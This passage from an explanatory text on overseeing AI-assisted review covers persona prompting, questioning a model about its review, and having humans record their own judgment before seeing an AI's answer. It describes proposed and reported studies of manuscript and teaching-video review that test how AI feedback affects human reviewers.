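A separate measure is to assign the model a persona, such as a sceptical auditor, but *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports that such personas redistribute a model's biases instead of reducing them. Questioning a model about its review could be more useful than warning it that it will be questioned, because the answers may expose a missed fault whether or not a warning would affect the review. The questioner should avoid revealing which answer they prefer.

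### Recording human judgment first

When people review evidence with an AI model, they may adopt the model's answer before forming their own judgment. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI, found that seeing a model's answer first appeared to make participants look for reasons to believe it. Reviewers could avoid this by recording their own judgment before they see the model's answer.

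*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment that uses this order but has not begun recruitment. Fifty students would each review four of ten manuscripts and lock their reviews. Half would then reconsider the manuscripts with a fixed list of concerns written by an AI, and the other half would spend the same time reconsidering them without help. The AI would not give an overall score or recommend acceptance or rejection.

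The main outcome is the share of expert-confirmed serious problems that the students find. The researchers would also count false alarms, and correct criticisms that students withdraw or soften without good reason. Because everyone gets a second look, the experiment can separate the effect of the AI's feedback from the benefit of more time. It can't show whether locking the first review helps, because both groups lock theirs. Testing that would require a third group that sees the AI's feedback before forming an opinion.

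*EduPanel* (2026) describes a smaller study with the same order. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then scored them again with access to an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. This study also had no group that saw the AI's scores first.

Neither design tests for uneven scrutiny, because neither reverses a study's results. Yao and colleagues could test for it by giving some students a version of each manuscript with the opposite result, then checking whether students accept an AI's criticisms more readily when they dislike the finding.
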